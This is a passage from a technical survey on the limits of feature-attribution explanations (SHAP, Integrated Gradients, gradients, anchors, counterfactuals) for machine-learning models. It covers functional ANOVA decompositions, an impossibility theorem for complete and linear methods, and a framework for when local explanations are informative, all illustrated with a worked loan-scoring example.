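When the model contains interactions among more than n features, methods again disagree, this time about how to divide those interactions among the smaller terms. Suppose a model's only term is a three-way interaction worth 6 points, and the explanation may score only single features and pairs. The 2-Shapley values give each pair 3 points and each single feature −1. The Shapley-Taylor index, another higher-order method, keeps the main effects at their pure values of 0 and gives each pair 2 points. Both explanations are complete because their scores add up to 6, and the model again doesn't determine which is right.

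Many real models contain large interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg compared four types of classifier on four datasets and found high-order interactions in the nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples. This classifier tended to be less accurate than an additive model with no interactions. A model therefore doesn't always need high-order interactions to be accurate, although on the harder datasets at least one model with interactions usually did slightly better than the additive model.

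### Limits of the decomposition

The definition alone does not determine a unique decomposition. You can add a function of x₁ to its main effect and subtract it from an interaction that includes x₁ without changing the total, so choosing one decomposition requires a further condition. When features are independent, the usual conditions give the same terms, and the variances of those terms sum to the variance of the predictions. Neither holds when features are dependent.

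Even the meaning of "interaction" becomes less clear. Gevaert and Saeys use the marginal rule to decompose x₁ + x₂ + x₁·x₂ for correlated features with mean zero. Decomposing the resulting interaction term again produces new main effects, so the term was not a pure interaction by the method's own standard.

*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) uses a cleaner condition. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own features, so an interaction contains only information that its parts lack. Statisticians already knew this condition but had no explicit formula for dependent features. The paper derives one for features that take a finite number of categories. Splitting each term equally among its features gives a new version of SHAP values.

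If every combination of categories can occur, this decomposition is unique. The model f = x₁ then has one main effect, and x₂ gets no credit even if it is correlated with x₁, whereas the conditional rule can credit features the model doesn't use. But if x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the decomposition is not unique. At (1, 1) there is 0.5 to explain, and the condition allows any split between x₁ and x₂, including giving all of it to either one. Ferrere and colleagues consider this a minor problem in practice and prefer the simplest decomposition available, but it is a bigger problem for an applicant whose reasons depend on the split.

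The other obstacle is the number of terms, which is 2ᵈ for a model with d features. The home equity dataset that Han and colleagues used has 24 features, so it would need 16,777,216 terms for each applicant. Herren and colleagues observe that the statisticians who developed these tools mostly studied slow physics and engineering simulations with few inputs, whereas machine learning models are fast but may have thousands of inputs. Ferrere and colleagues put the practical limit for calculating every term at about 10,000 combinations of categories. Pure and full effects take much less computation, since each requires only two values of v.

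When a model is a sum of small parts, each part can be decomposed separately, which takes less computation. Hiabu and colleagues describe a model that adds two decision trees, one using two features and the other using three. Decomposing the trees separately takes 10 averages instead of the 31 needed to decompose the whole model at once. This makes exact calculation feasible for some popular tree-based models, provided the trees are shallow.

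Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate from data. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover a checkerboard pattern, whose only term is a single interaction, using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but they could only detect a seven-way interaction, not measure it well. With too few samples, false effects appeared among smaller groups of features.

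Some explanations fit the scheme only partly or not at all. LIME divides an interaction according to how it weights the altered copies, so its attributions for the applicant changed with the weights. Gevaert and Saeys show that LIME for tables fits their framework if it replaces removed features with fixed baseline values. LIME for images may not fit, because it first cuts each picture into segments, and the number of segments varies. Fumagalli and colleagues say that their framework doesn't fully cover LIME, because LIME relies on a measure of distance.

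Counterfactual explanations are outside this framework too, since an altered application that would succeed has no terms to divide.

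## Why complete and linear methods can fail to predict model behaviour

Shapley values of 3 for late payments and 2 for debt correctly divide the refused applicant's score. But the applicant probably wants to know something more practical, such as whether paying off some debt would lower the score. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a method is both complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and the common version of SHAP are, there may be no way to use its attributions to answer such questions better than by guessing.

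### Turning a question into a test

An end-task is the specific question a user wants an explanation to answer. Bilodeau and colleagues write it as a choice between two hypotheses about the model. For the applicant's debt, these could be:

- H₀: a small increase in debt does not raise the score.
- H₁: a small increase in debt raises the score.

"Small" means within a distance δ, which defines the neighbourhood. The user sees the attributions but not the model. A test is any rule that turns the attributions into an answer, such as "choose H₁ if the attribution for debt is above 0.5". The rule can be arbitrarily complicated and can include random choices.

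Two numbers describe how good a test is:

sensitivity = the lowest chance of answering H₁, over all models in the class where H₁ is true

specificity = the lowest chance of answering H₀, over all models in the class where H₀ is true

Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case measures here, so a single model on which the test fails is enough to give it a low score. Ignoring the attributions and answering H₁ with probability p gives a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. These add up to 1 for any p, while a perfect test would reach 2.

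The theorem has three premises:

1. The attribution method is complete and linear.
2. The baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood, so at least some baseline inputs differ from the applicant by more than δ in the feature of interest.
3. The class of possible models is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, which are straight segments joined at kinks. Many neural networks compute functions of exactly this kind.

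The conclusion is that for every test of how the model behaves inside the neighbourhood,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing already achieves this, so in the worst case the attributions add nothing.

### The proof, with one feature

If a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which has to be the prediction minus the average prediction on the baseline:

φ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

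Take an input of x = 0.1, a neighbourhood from 0 to 0.2, and a baseline spread evenly between 0 and 1. Now consider three models. Inside the neighbourhood, one rises (f(x) = x), one is flat (f(x) = 0.1) and one falls (f(x) = 0.2 − x). All three predict 0.1 at the input. Beyond 0.2, each continues as a straight line with a slope s that we are free to choose. Averaging over the baseline gives these attributions:

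- Rising: φ = −0.08 − 0.32s
- Flat: φ = −0.32s
- Falling: φ = 0.08 − 0.32s

Any attribution is therefore possible for any of the three, with the right slope outside the neighbourhood:

| Behaviour near x = 0.1 | Slope beyond 0.2 for φ = 1 | For φ = 0 | For φ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | −3.375 | −0.25 | 2.875 |
| Flat | −3.125 | 0 | 3.125 |
| Falling | −2.875 | 0.25 | 3.375 |

The rest of the proof is short:

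1. Pick any attribution, say 0, and let p be the chance that the test answers "rising" when it sees that number.
2. Some rising model has this attribution, so the sensitivity is at most p.
3. Some falling model has it too, and the test wrongly answers "rising" for that model with the same chance p. The specificity is therefore at most 1 − p.
4. The sum is at most 1.

One attribution shared by both kinds of model is enough for the argument. In the φ = 0 column, the slopes outside the neighbourhood are −0.25 and 0.25, much gentler than the slopes of 1 and −1 inside it, so the test can fail even on models that aren't extreme. Knowing the prediction wouldn't help either, since all of these models predict 0.1.

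Linearity extends the proof to several features. Suppose the model is a sum of one-feature functions. By linearity, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function, so it stays the same if all the other functions become zero. That leaves a one-feature model, and completeness then gives

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)]

provided that unused features get zero. (If they don't, the formula gains a fixed offset, which makes no difference to the proof.) We can now bend one feature's function outside the neighbourhood without disturbing any other attribution, so seeing the whole list doesn't help the user either.

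The published theorem covers SHAP only under the marginal rule, since the conditional rule breaks linearity when features are correlated. This exemption is limited because the two rules coincide when features are independent, and the same construction then applies to both.

### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two end-tasks. The first is recourse, which means determining whether increasing a feature would give a higher output, on average, than decreasing it. The second is determining whether a feature is locally spurious, meaning that no change to it within the neighbourhood affects the output. The alternative hypothesis to spuriousness is that some such change moves the output by at least a chosen amount ε.

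For a loan example, suppose the score is late payments plus some function of debt. The applicant is still at (1, 2), the baseline is still (0, 0), and the lender still refuses anyone who scores 4 or more. Here are three possible functions of debt:

| Points from debt | Attribution for debt | Score now | Score after paying off a quarter | Score after paying off half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise steadily to 4 at a debt of 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
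| Rise steadily to 5 at a debt of 1.5, then fall to 4 at a debt of 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.33 |
| Rise steadily to 4 at a debt of 1, then stay there | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all give (1, 4) for all three models, so each method identifies debt as the main reason for the refusal. Yet paying off half the debt leads to approval only under the first model. Under the second, paying off a quarter makes the score worse. Under the third, debt is locally spurious, and paying off half of it would not help the applicant.

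The second model's score rises and then falls, which is odd for debt but plausible for features such as age or the number of open accounts.

An attribution of zero can also be misleading, because the model may still be sensitive to the feature. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) discusses the model cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), with both features distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1/4, the Shapley value of x₁ is zero because the cosine equals its average, but the model is at its steepest in x₁ there, with a slope of about −6.3.

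### Why the gradient succeeds for small changes

The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It also depends only on the model's behaviour right at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that when the model is smooth, one can use the gradient to answer questions about small enough changes to the input.

Suppose the slope changes by at most M for each unit of x. The straight line given by the gradient then misses the true output by at most Mh²/2 after a change of h. Now consider two hypotheses about the largest change in output within distance δ. Under H₀ it is at most εδ/2, and under H₁ it is more than εδ. A little algebra gives

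H₀: |slope at x| ≤ ε/2 + Mδ/2

H₁: |slope at x| > ε − Mδ/2

If δ is at most ε/(2M), these ranges don't overlap, so a cutoff on the gradient always gives the right answer. For larger changes, or for models with a kink just beyond the input, the gradient can also fail.

On the lender's original model, x₁ + x₁·x₂², the slope for debt is 4 at the applicant's position. This suggests that reducing debt by 0.25 would lower the score from 5 to 4, but the true score would be 4.06. The error is small, yet an applicant who paid off slightly more than 0.25 would still be refused.

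Assuming that the model is smooth doesn't necessarily prevent SHAP or Integrated Gradients from failing. If the limit on how sharply a model can bend is loose enough, a smooth model that rises near the input can have the same attribution as one that falls there, because the two can differ outside that neighbourhood in a way that offsets the local difference.

This result differs from the no free lunch theorem of Han and colleagues. They fix a model and an explanation, then show that the explanation does badly in some other neighbourhood, possibly a long way from the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the neighbourhood the user cares about and vary the model, and the failure happens inside that neighbourhood. The gradient also illustrates the difference, because it can be used to answer questions about small changes correctly even though the no free lunch theorem applies to it, as it does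 to every other method.

Han and colleagues also say that once someone specifies a neighbourhood, the matching version of their framework gives the best explanation. By that standard, it is not very surprising that Integrated Gradients does poorly on questions about the input's immediate surroundings, because it fits the model along the whole line from baseline to input. The impossibility theorem shows how poorly it can do on such questions.

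### Models drawn at random

A worst case might be very rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study a family of models on average. The models are

f(x) = a·xⁿ − x

at the input x = 1, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. The baseline has mean 0. If mₙ is the average of Xⁿ over the baseline, then:

- the slope at the input is n·a − 1
- the attribution is f(1) − E[f(X)] = a·(1 − mₙ) − 1

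When n = 2 and m₂ = 0.6, the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The attribution is 0.4a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 2.5. So their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens in about 30% of draws.

Being right 70% of the time isn't useful here, because the slope is negative in 69% of draws and always answering "falling" would do almost as well. When the slope is positive, the attribution is positive only 2% of the time.

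In one worse case, n = 4 and the baseline is standard normal, so m₄ is 3 and the attribution becomes −2a − 1, which has the wrong sign in 71% of draws.

This result is narrower than the main theorem because it covers only the sign of the attribution, not every way of reading it. Someone who knew n and the baseline could recover a from the attribution, 0.4a − 1, and find the exact slope, but real users don't know that their model belongs to such a simple family.

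### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and used 20 test inputs to measure how well they could answer the recourse and spurious-feature questions from the attributions. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which show the rate of correct "yes" answers against the rate of false ones as the cutoff for answering "yes" changes; guessing produces a diagonal line.

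SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than the diagonal. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which aren't complete, did better in some settings but not reliably. These curves measure ordinary performance instead of the worst case, so they are evidence that normal training can produce networks on which complete and linear methods do poorly. But twenty inputs is a small number, and how often the methods fail will depend on the data and the size of the changes.

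In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found something similar inside a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into components that are easier to interpret. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these components, and explained the probes with several attribution methods. Finally, they altered 116 components of GPT-2 Small one at a time and measured how far its preference shifted between the words "wonderful" and "awful".

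For a neural-network probe, the sizes of the SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions had a modest rank correlation of 0.28 with the sizes of the measured effects. Neither method predicted the direction of the effects (correlations of −0.16 and −0.05, neither statistically significant). For a linear probe, the weights, which are its gradient, predicted direction with a correlation of 0.41, while SHAP's correlation was −0.05.

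Part of this apparent confirmation of the theorem probably comes from averaging the attributions over many sentences. In a linear probe, SHAP multiplies each weight by the component's difference from its average, and those differences nearly cancel when averaged, whatever the weight is. When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared attributions with effects one sentence at a time, SHAP's correlations with direction were positive but weak, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.10 for the neural one. The attributions also describe the probe, whereas the interventions changed the language model.

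Their other findings don't depend on the averaging problem. When they added a clause with a known sentiment to a neutral sentence, attributions identified the affected components with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the area was 0.52. On the neural probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another fairly well (0.42 to 0.80) but matched the measured effects poorly. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them predicts the model's behaviour correctly.

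### Is the worst case relevant?

An obvious objection to the theorem is that nobody deploys a worst-case model. Its definitions give full weight to every function in the class, including functions that no training procedure would produce. The theorem may not apply if a lender's model comes from a much smaller class. For example, suppose a user knows that the score either always rises or always falls with debt, and that the applicant owes more than anyone in the baseline. A positive attribution for debt then means that the score rises with debt, at least if the model is a sum of one-feature functions.

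But the user has to learn this about the model from another source, because the attributions don't show it. A lender that has restricted its model's output to rise with debt can say so, but then the applicant already knows the direction. The experiments are also evidence that the theorem matters in practice. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects separate examples in which SHAP scores mislead, covering classification, regression, and continuous and differentiable models. It argues that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of many publications that relied on SHAP. Such examples prove that failures exist in simple-looking models, but they don't show how common failures are.

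*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines an end-task in a different way that avoids worst cases. A decision-maker chooses among several actions without knowing the true state of the world, and the payoff depends on both the action and the state. In a medical example, treating a patient has a payoff of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, while not treating has a fixed payoff of ε. The best policy is to treat when the probability of disease is above ε, and an explanation is useful if it improves the expected payoff.

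Judging SHAP by its expected payoff gives little weight to a rare bad model, which seems fairer. But the expected payoff depends on how likely each model is, and nobody has a credible probability distribution over the networks a lender might have trained. Without one, the worst-case result at least shows what a user can be sure of.

### Is it the wrong question for SHAP?

Defenders of SHAP can say that it was meant to compare a prediction with a baseline, not to predict the effect of small changes. It makes this comparison correctly in every example above. In all three debt models, the person's debt does add 4 points relative to having no debt.

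Enouen and Liu reply most directly to Bilodeau and colleagues. They call gradient-like tests of SHAP "ill-posed", because a SHAP value describes the height of a function and not its slope. They say the slope should instead be estimated from how the SHAP value changes as the feature varies. They prove that if a model has no interactions, its SHAP values along the full range of each feature recover the whole model, and so can be used to answer any question about it, including those in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests.

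In the one-feature example, comparing SHAP values at two points shows whether the model is rising or falling. Both models have a SHAP value of φ = 0 at x = 0.1, but at x = 0.15 the value is 0.05 for the rising model and −0.05 for the falling one.

But the change in the SHAP value here is exactly the change in the prediction. Anyone able to compute SHAP at 0.15 could have run the model there instead, with less work. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that their result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which is about the attribution at a single input. An applicant would normally get only that one list of numbers.

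They argue that SHAP's real weakness is its handling of interactions, which Bilodeau and colleagues' tests can't reveal because the tests change one feature at a time. In the lender's original model, the Shapley value of late payments for someone with a debt of 2 is 3x₁, which has a slope of 3, while the score has a slope of 5. Varying late payments doesn't recover the missing 2, because the Shapley value assigns half of the interaction to debt.

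As a practical check, Enouen and Liu therefore suggest training an additive model on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset. This is a good check for interactions, but it doesn't protect someone who gets only one list of attributions. The three debt models, for example, are additive and would all pass.

Another response is to keep the baseline inside the neighbourhood, so that the theorem's second premise no longer holds. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) proposes Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to baseline inputs close to the one being explained and still satisfies Shapley's axioms. In one example, the model is at a local minimum but above its overall average. SHAP gives a positive attribution there, but Neighbourhood SHAP gives a negative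 one because the prediction is lower than those for nearby inputs.

Neighbourhood SHAP's weights never reach zero, so distant inputs keep some influence and the theorem still applies unless someone adds a strict cutoff. Even with a cutoff, the method can't be used to answer the recourse question, because it measures a different local property: whether a prediction is high or low compared with its neighbours. If the nearby data are spread evenly around the input and the model is linear there, the prediction equals the local average and the attribution is 0, whether the slope is positive or negative.

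So SHAP's defenders are right that it calculates what it was designed to calculate. But many people use it for other questions, including recourse, which a refused applicant would naturally think about. The theorem is best read as a limit on those uses. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) count it as support for their broader conjecture that useful explanations exist only when the model is simple.

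### Could users read the attributions better?

The experiments test only one way of reading attributions, and some of the failures on trained networks might disappear with a better one. Even for the simple model f(x) = x, an input of 0.1 gets an attribution of −0.4 if the baseline averages 0.5. Someone who takes a negative attribution to mean that raising the feature lowers the output would be wrong. Dividing the attribution by the difference between the input and the baseline average, also −0.4, gives the correct slope of 1.

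The theorem covers every rule for reading the attributions, so it doesn't have this weakness. Dividing by the distance would not have distinguished the three debt models, because their attributions, inputs and baselines are identical. The correction works for linear models but becomes less reliable the more nonlinear a model is, and a user who sees only the attributions can't tell how nonlinear the model is.

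### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the end-task precisely and then running the model on altered inputs to solve it. The lender could answer the refused applicant's question this way with two evaluations and no attributions. A debt of 1.8 gives a score of 4.24, which is still a refusal, and a debt of 1.7 gives 3.89, which is an approval.

Answering questions about a whole range of changes requires random sampling. For recourse, the lender can draw n altered applications with more debt and n with less, then compare the average scores. If outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the true averages differ by at least 0.1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of picking the wrong direction is at most e^(−0.01n), which is below 5% with 300 draws on each side. Unlike the attribution-based tests, this test can be made as accurate as the user wants by evaluating the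 model more times, and the model's behaviour outside the neighbourhood doesn't affect it.

Testing whether any combination of changes could move the output takes many more model evaluations as the number of features grows. Suppose the model's output changes gradually, so that a large effect at one point means a noticeable effect throughout a region that covers 40% of the allowed range of each feature. With d features, a random point lands in that region with probability 0.4ᵈ. To have a 90% chance of landing there at least once, we need 5 evaluations for one feature and about 22,000 for ten. Bilodeau and colleagues' example with ten features also needs about 20,000.

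That is a lot, but computing exact Shapley values for ten features also takes many evaluations, roughly 100,000 with a background sample of 100 rows.

The count applies only if the largest effect is away from the edge of the allowed range. If it is at a corner, only half of the region's width in each feature lies inside the range, and ten features would need more than 22 million evaluations. This happens in ordinary cases, such as when a score rises with every feature. Checking all 1,024 corners would then take far fewer evaluations than random sampling.

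Answering a question about a single feature takes far fewer model evaluations. At 5 per feature, the lender could check ten features separately with 50 evaluations, but it would miss effects that appear only when two features change together.

Like attribution, direct querying requires someone to choose the neighbourhood, and the altered inputs can be combinations that never occur. It covers only the behaviour someone thinks to test, so it's less help to an engineer who doesn't yet know what to look for. It also requires access to the model, which applicants rarely have, so the lender would have to run the queries and report the results.

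## When an explanation tells us anything about the model

A refused loan applicant who can't query the lender's model has only a score and perhaps one explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask what such a person can learn about how the model treats other inputs in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, also circulated as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*). Their framework doesn't require a specific end-task, unlike the hypothesis-testing theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

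### The definition

The user starts with a class F of models that the lender might be using. An example is all decision trees of depth three, which ask at most three yes-or-no questions before giving a score. Seeing the prediction f(x₀) for an applicant x₀ narrows the class, and seeing the explanation may narrow it further:

F_predict = all models g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all models g in F_predict for which the same explanation is correct at x₀

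If the two sets are identical, the explanation is trivial. If it rules out at least one model, it is non-trivial. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if it makes the remaining set strictly less complex. They measure this with Rademacher complexity:

R_n(F) = E_{x,σ} [ max over g in F of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ·g(xᵢ) ]

We calculate it by drawing n people x₁, …, x_n from the data and flipping a coin to give each one a label σᵢ of +1 or −1. We then find the model in F whose scores best match the labels, and average the quality of that match over many draws. A high value means the class can fit random labels well, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains. When scores lie between −1 and 1, a class that can match any labels has a complexity of 1. A single model has a complexity of 0 because its matches and mismatches cancel on average.

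An explanation is therefore informative if R_n(F_explain) < R_n(F_predict).

Suppose the user knows that the model is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1, that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the prediction at 0.5 is 0. For n = 1, the best match to a random label at x is |x − 0.5|, which averages 0.25, so the complexity is 0.25. The gradient gives the slope, which leaves only one possible line and reduces the complexity to 0, so no explanation of a linear model can be more informative than the gradient.

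At the other extreme, the explanation "your score is 5 because your score is 5" is perfectly faithful to the model but trivial. Any explanation that someone produces without looking at the model, such as naming the applicant's largest feature, is also trivial.

The gradient of a depth-three tree is non-trivial but uninformative. A tree's scores form flat steps, so the gradient is zero unless a step's edge passes exactly through the applicant. A gradient of zero rules out the trees with such an edge. But for each tree ruled out, another tree with the edge moved very slightly gives the same scores to all n people in the sample, so the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as before.

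### Why a gradient can reveal nothing

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable. The proof compares the two sets directly:

1. Draw n people and give them random labels. If the features are continuous, nobody in the sample coincides exactly with the applicant, so a small enough ball around the applicant contains none of them.
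2. Take any model in F_predict. Inside the ball, bend it so that its gradient at the applicant equals the reported one. Leave it unchanged everywhere else.
3. The bent model belongs to F_explain and gives the n people the same scores as before. F_explain therefore fits the labels as well as F_predict does.

The change can be tiny. Among applicants with one late payment, the lender's score is 1 + x₂², which has a slope of 4 at a debt of 2. To make the slope −4 instead, add

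−8 · (x₂ − 2) · B((x₂ − 2)/0.001)

where B is a smooth bump that equals 1 at zero and vanishes beyond ±1. The score at a debt of exactly 2 stays at 5. No other score changes by more than 0.008, and scores more than 0.001 away from a debt of 2 don't change at all. The same bending works at any finite number of points, so collecting more gradients wouldn't help.

For gradients to be informative, the user must know a limit on how fast the model's slope can change, as well as a limit on its steepness. With only a steepness limit, the model could bend suddenly near an input, which changes the gradient there. The bend may slightly worsen the model's fit to the labels, but this effect shrinks to zero as the bent region shrinks. Polynomials with a known maximum degree and bounded coefficients satisfy both limits, so gradients are informative for them, but not for polynomials of unlimited degree.

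Even a nearly linear model can be too complex in this sense. If the user knows that the model stays within a small distance ε of some straight line but can't rule out tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient may reflect only a wiggle rather than the slope of the line.

### SHAP depends on more of the model, but can still reveal nothing

SHAP values average predictions over the whole population, so changing the model only near the applicant won't reproduce them. We can also learn one fact about the whole model from them, because by completeness its average prediction equals the applicant's prediction minus the sum of the SHAP values.

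That still leaves a lot open, because with d features the SHAP values give only d equations for 2ᵈ − 1 unknown averages. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP under the marginal rule is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Apart from the overall average, the SHAP values depend only on predictions for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If all features are continuous, nobody in a random sample shares one. A deep tree can therefore put a tiny box around each sampled person and assign any score inside it.

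The boxes may shift the average, so scores elsewhere in the tree have to be adjusted to compensate. Suppose scores range from −1 to 1 and there are ten boxes, each containing 0.1% of the population. The boxes shift the average by at most 0.02, which can be canceled by moving the scores of half the population by up to 0.04. The published theorem covers every tree, but it needs an exception. If the average is exactly 1, the highest possible score, then practically everyone must score 1, and the SHAP values determine almost the entire model.

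Limiting a tree's depth makes SHAP informative. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves (final scores). If it needs all of them to fit the sampled people, it has none left to correct the average. The proof requires a sample of at least 2ᴷ people, or 8 at depth 3 and 1,024 at depth 10.

SHAP is uninformative even for additive models, which are sums of one-feature functions, if those functions can be trees of unlimited depth. Each SHAP value is the height of one feature's curve above the curve's average, and one height doesn't limit the rest of the curve. Bordt and von Luxburg's result that SHAP recovers additive models requires SHAP values along the full range of each feature.

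The premise of continuous features matters here because many loan applicants share exact values for features such as the number of late payments. Another of the paper's results fits that case better. If the model is constant on each cell of a known grid and every cell contains some of the population, SHAP is informative once the sample has at least one person for every cell but the applicant's. For ten yes-or-no features, that takes 1,023 people. If the data occupy only the grid's diagonal, as when two features are always equal, and the user already knows the average score, SHAP is uninformative again, because changing the model's predictions for inputs that never occur could give it any value.

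### Anchors and counterfactuals

An anchor is a rule that describes a box of inputs around the applicant. It comes with a precision, which is the share of people in the box who get the same decision as the applicant. The lender could say that it refuses everyone with at least 1 late payment and a debt of at least 2. This anchor has a precision of 100%, because the score rises with both features and is already 5 at the lowest corner of the box.

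If the precision were 99%, the anchor would be uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree could place the exceptions on exactly the sampled people, in tiny leaves that together make up only 1% of the box. A precision of 100% allows no exceptions, so the anchor is informative at any tree depth, as long as the box contains a positive share of the population.

Günther and colleagues distinguish weak counterfactual explanations from strong ones. A weak counterfactual is any altered application that gets a different decision, and a strong one is the closest such application. For the refused applicant at (1, 2), one weak counterfactual is (1, 1.7), which scores 3.89. The closest approvals are near (0.86, 1.91), about 0.166 away. Knowing this, the applicant can conclude that the lender would refuse everyone within 0.165 of (1, 2). The weak counterfactual doesn't support that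 conclusion. The usual software returns weak counterfactuals because it searches for a nearby change without checking that it is the closest.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the user knows only that the model is | Informative if the user also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable | Limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP (marginal) | A decision tree | A limit on depth |
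| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree | A limit on depth |
| Weak counterfactual | A decision tree, or a continuous or differentiable function | A limit on depth (for trees) or on steepness (for functions) |

If the model is Lipschitz continuous, meaning there is a limit on how steeply its score can change, a weak counterfactual also constrains the scores of nearby points. If the score can change by at most 10 points per unit of distance, then everyone within 0.011 of (1, 1.7) also scores below the cutoff of 4. That calculation uses the counterfactual's score of 3.89, which the published result assumes the user knows. But knowing only that the applicant was approved would still reduce the Rademacher complexity, because people very close to an approved applicant can't score far above the cutoff.

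### Guarantees that cover a region

Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals are informative for even the largest model classes in the paper because they guarantee how the model behaves across a whole region of inputs. A random sample has some chance of including points from that region, and when it does, models consistent with the explanation can't fit labels that contradict the guarantee.

Gradients can also come with a regional guarantee if the lender states a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. Günther and colleagues prove that this guarantee makes the gradient informative for all differentiable models with bounded slopes. Suppose the lender guarantees, for applicants with one late payment, that the slope of 4 changes by at most 2 per unit of debt between debts of 1.5 and 2.5. Reducing the debt by 0.3 then lowers the score by 1.2, with an error of at most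 2·0.3²/2 = 0.09. The new score must be between 3.71 and 3.89, so the applicant can be sure of approval without querying the model.

Sampling alone can't guarantee that an anchor has no exceptions. If 300 random people from the anchor's box are all refused, the lender can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 1% of the box. Some exceptions could still exist, so for deep trees the anchor remains uninformative. Proving that there are no exceptions requires analysing the model itself, which is easy for the lender's formula and much harder for a large network.

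*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies outside auditors who see only decisions and their explanations, and who pool them to check whether they are consistent. It proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries such an audit needs.

### Is this the right test?

An uninformative explanation can still be true and useful. An applicant would probably want to know that the lender refuses 99% of people in similar circumstances. If the exceptions fell at random, predicting refusal for another person in the box would be right 99% of the time. The explanation is still uninformative under the definition because the tree could have its exceptions in the worst possible places. SHAP's information about the average score also doesn't count under the definition when the class includes trees of any depth, although an applicant may want to know how far above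 average they are.

Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that an explanation only needs to account for one decision. They reply that every popular method evaluates the model at other inputs, so its results should restrict how the model can behave there. This standard is reasonable when people use a method to draw conclusions about the model, but less convincing for someone who only wants a correct comparison with the average applicant. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

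*Explanations are a Means to an End* illustrates the opposite problem, where an informative explanation may have no value for a decision. If a decision-maker already makes the best possible use of the features and the prediction to judge whether a patient has a disease, an explanation computed from them adds no evidence about the disease, so it can't improve the decision. It could still reveal a great deal about the model to someone who doesn't know its formula.

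Informativeness also depends on the user's prior knowledge. The lender's formula, x₁ + x₁·x₂², is a polynomial of degree three. Its gradient is informative to someone who knows that the degree is at most three and the coefficients are bounded, but not to someone who knows only that the formula is differentiable. The gradient adds nothing for someone who already knows it. The paper's alternative title is slightly misleading, since an explanation of a simple model can be uninformative if the user can't rule out complicated ones. The lender could make an existing explanation informative just by disclosing a limit on the model's complexity.

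The definition also counts any reduction in complexity, however small. Suppose the user knows that the slope for debt is always between −10 and 10. Before seeing the gradient, all they can say is that the score at a debt of 1.7 lies between 2 and 8. The gradient of 4 narrows this range by an amount that depends on how fast the slope can change:

| Largest change in slope per unit of debt | Possible scores at a debt of 1.7 |
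|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 to 3.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.02 to 7.90 |

The gradient is informative in both rows, but the applicant can use it to predict the decision only in the first. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet measure how much information an explanation provides. They note that accurate image classifiers can have low curvature, but that the class of low-curvature functions is still quite complex. Without a measure of how informative an explanation is, the negative results are easier to interpret than the positive ones. The negative results support the paper's argument that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing and regulation, including under the EU's AI Act, unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability.

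### Limits based on the length of an explanation

Two other papers look for limits on explanations of any kind. Both use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. Their premises are narrower than their titles suggest.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function g that stands in for the model f. Its central theorem is that if g's shortest program is sufficiently shorter than f's, the two functions must differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, g's program would also compute f, so f's shortest program couldn't be longer than g's.

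This is correct, but one differing input may not matter, especially if it never occurs. Rao also shows that the error is at least as large as the smallest possible gap between two different outputs. This lower bound is a full error on one input for a yes-or-no decision, but zero for a continuous score, because the gap can be arbitrarily small.

Other results in the paper claim more than their proofs support:

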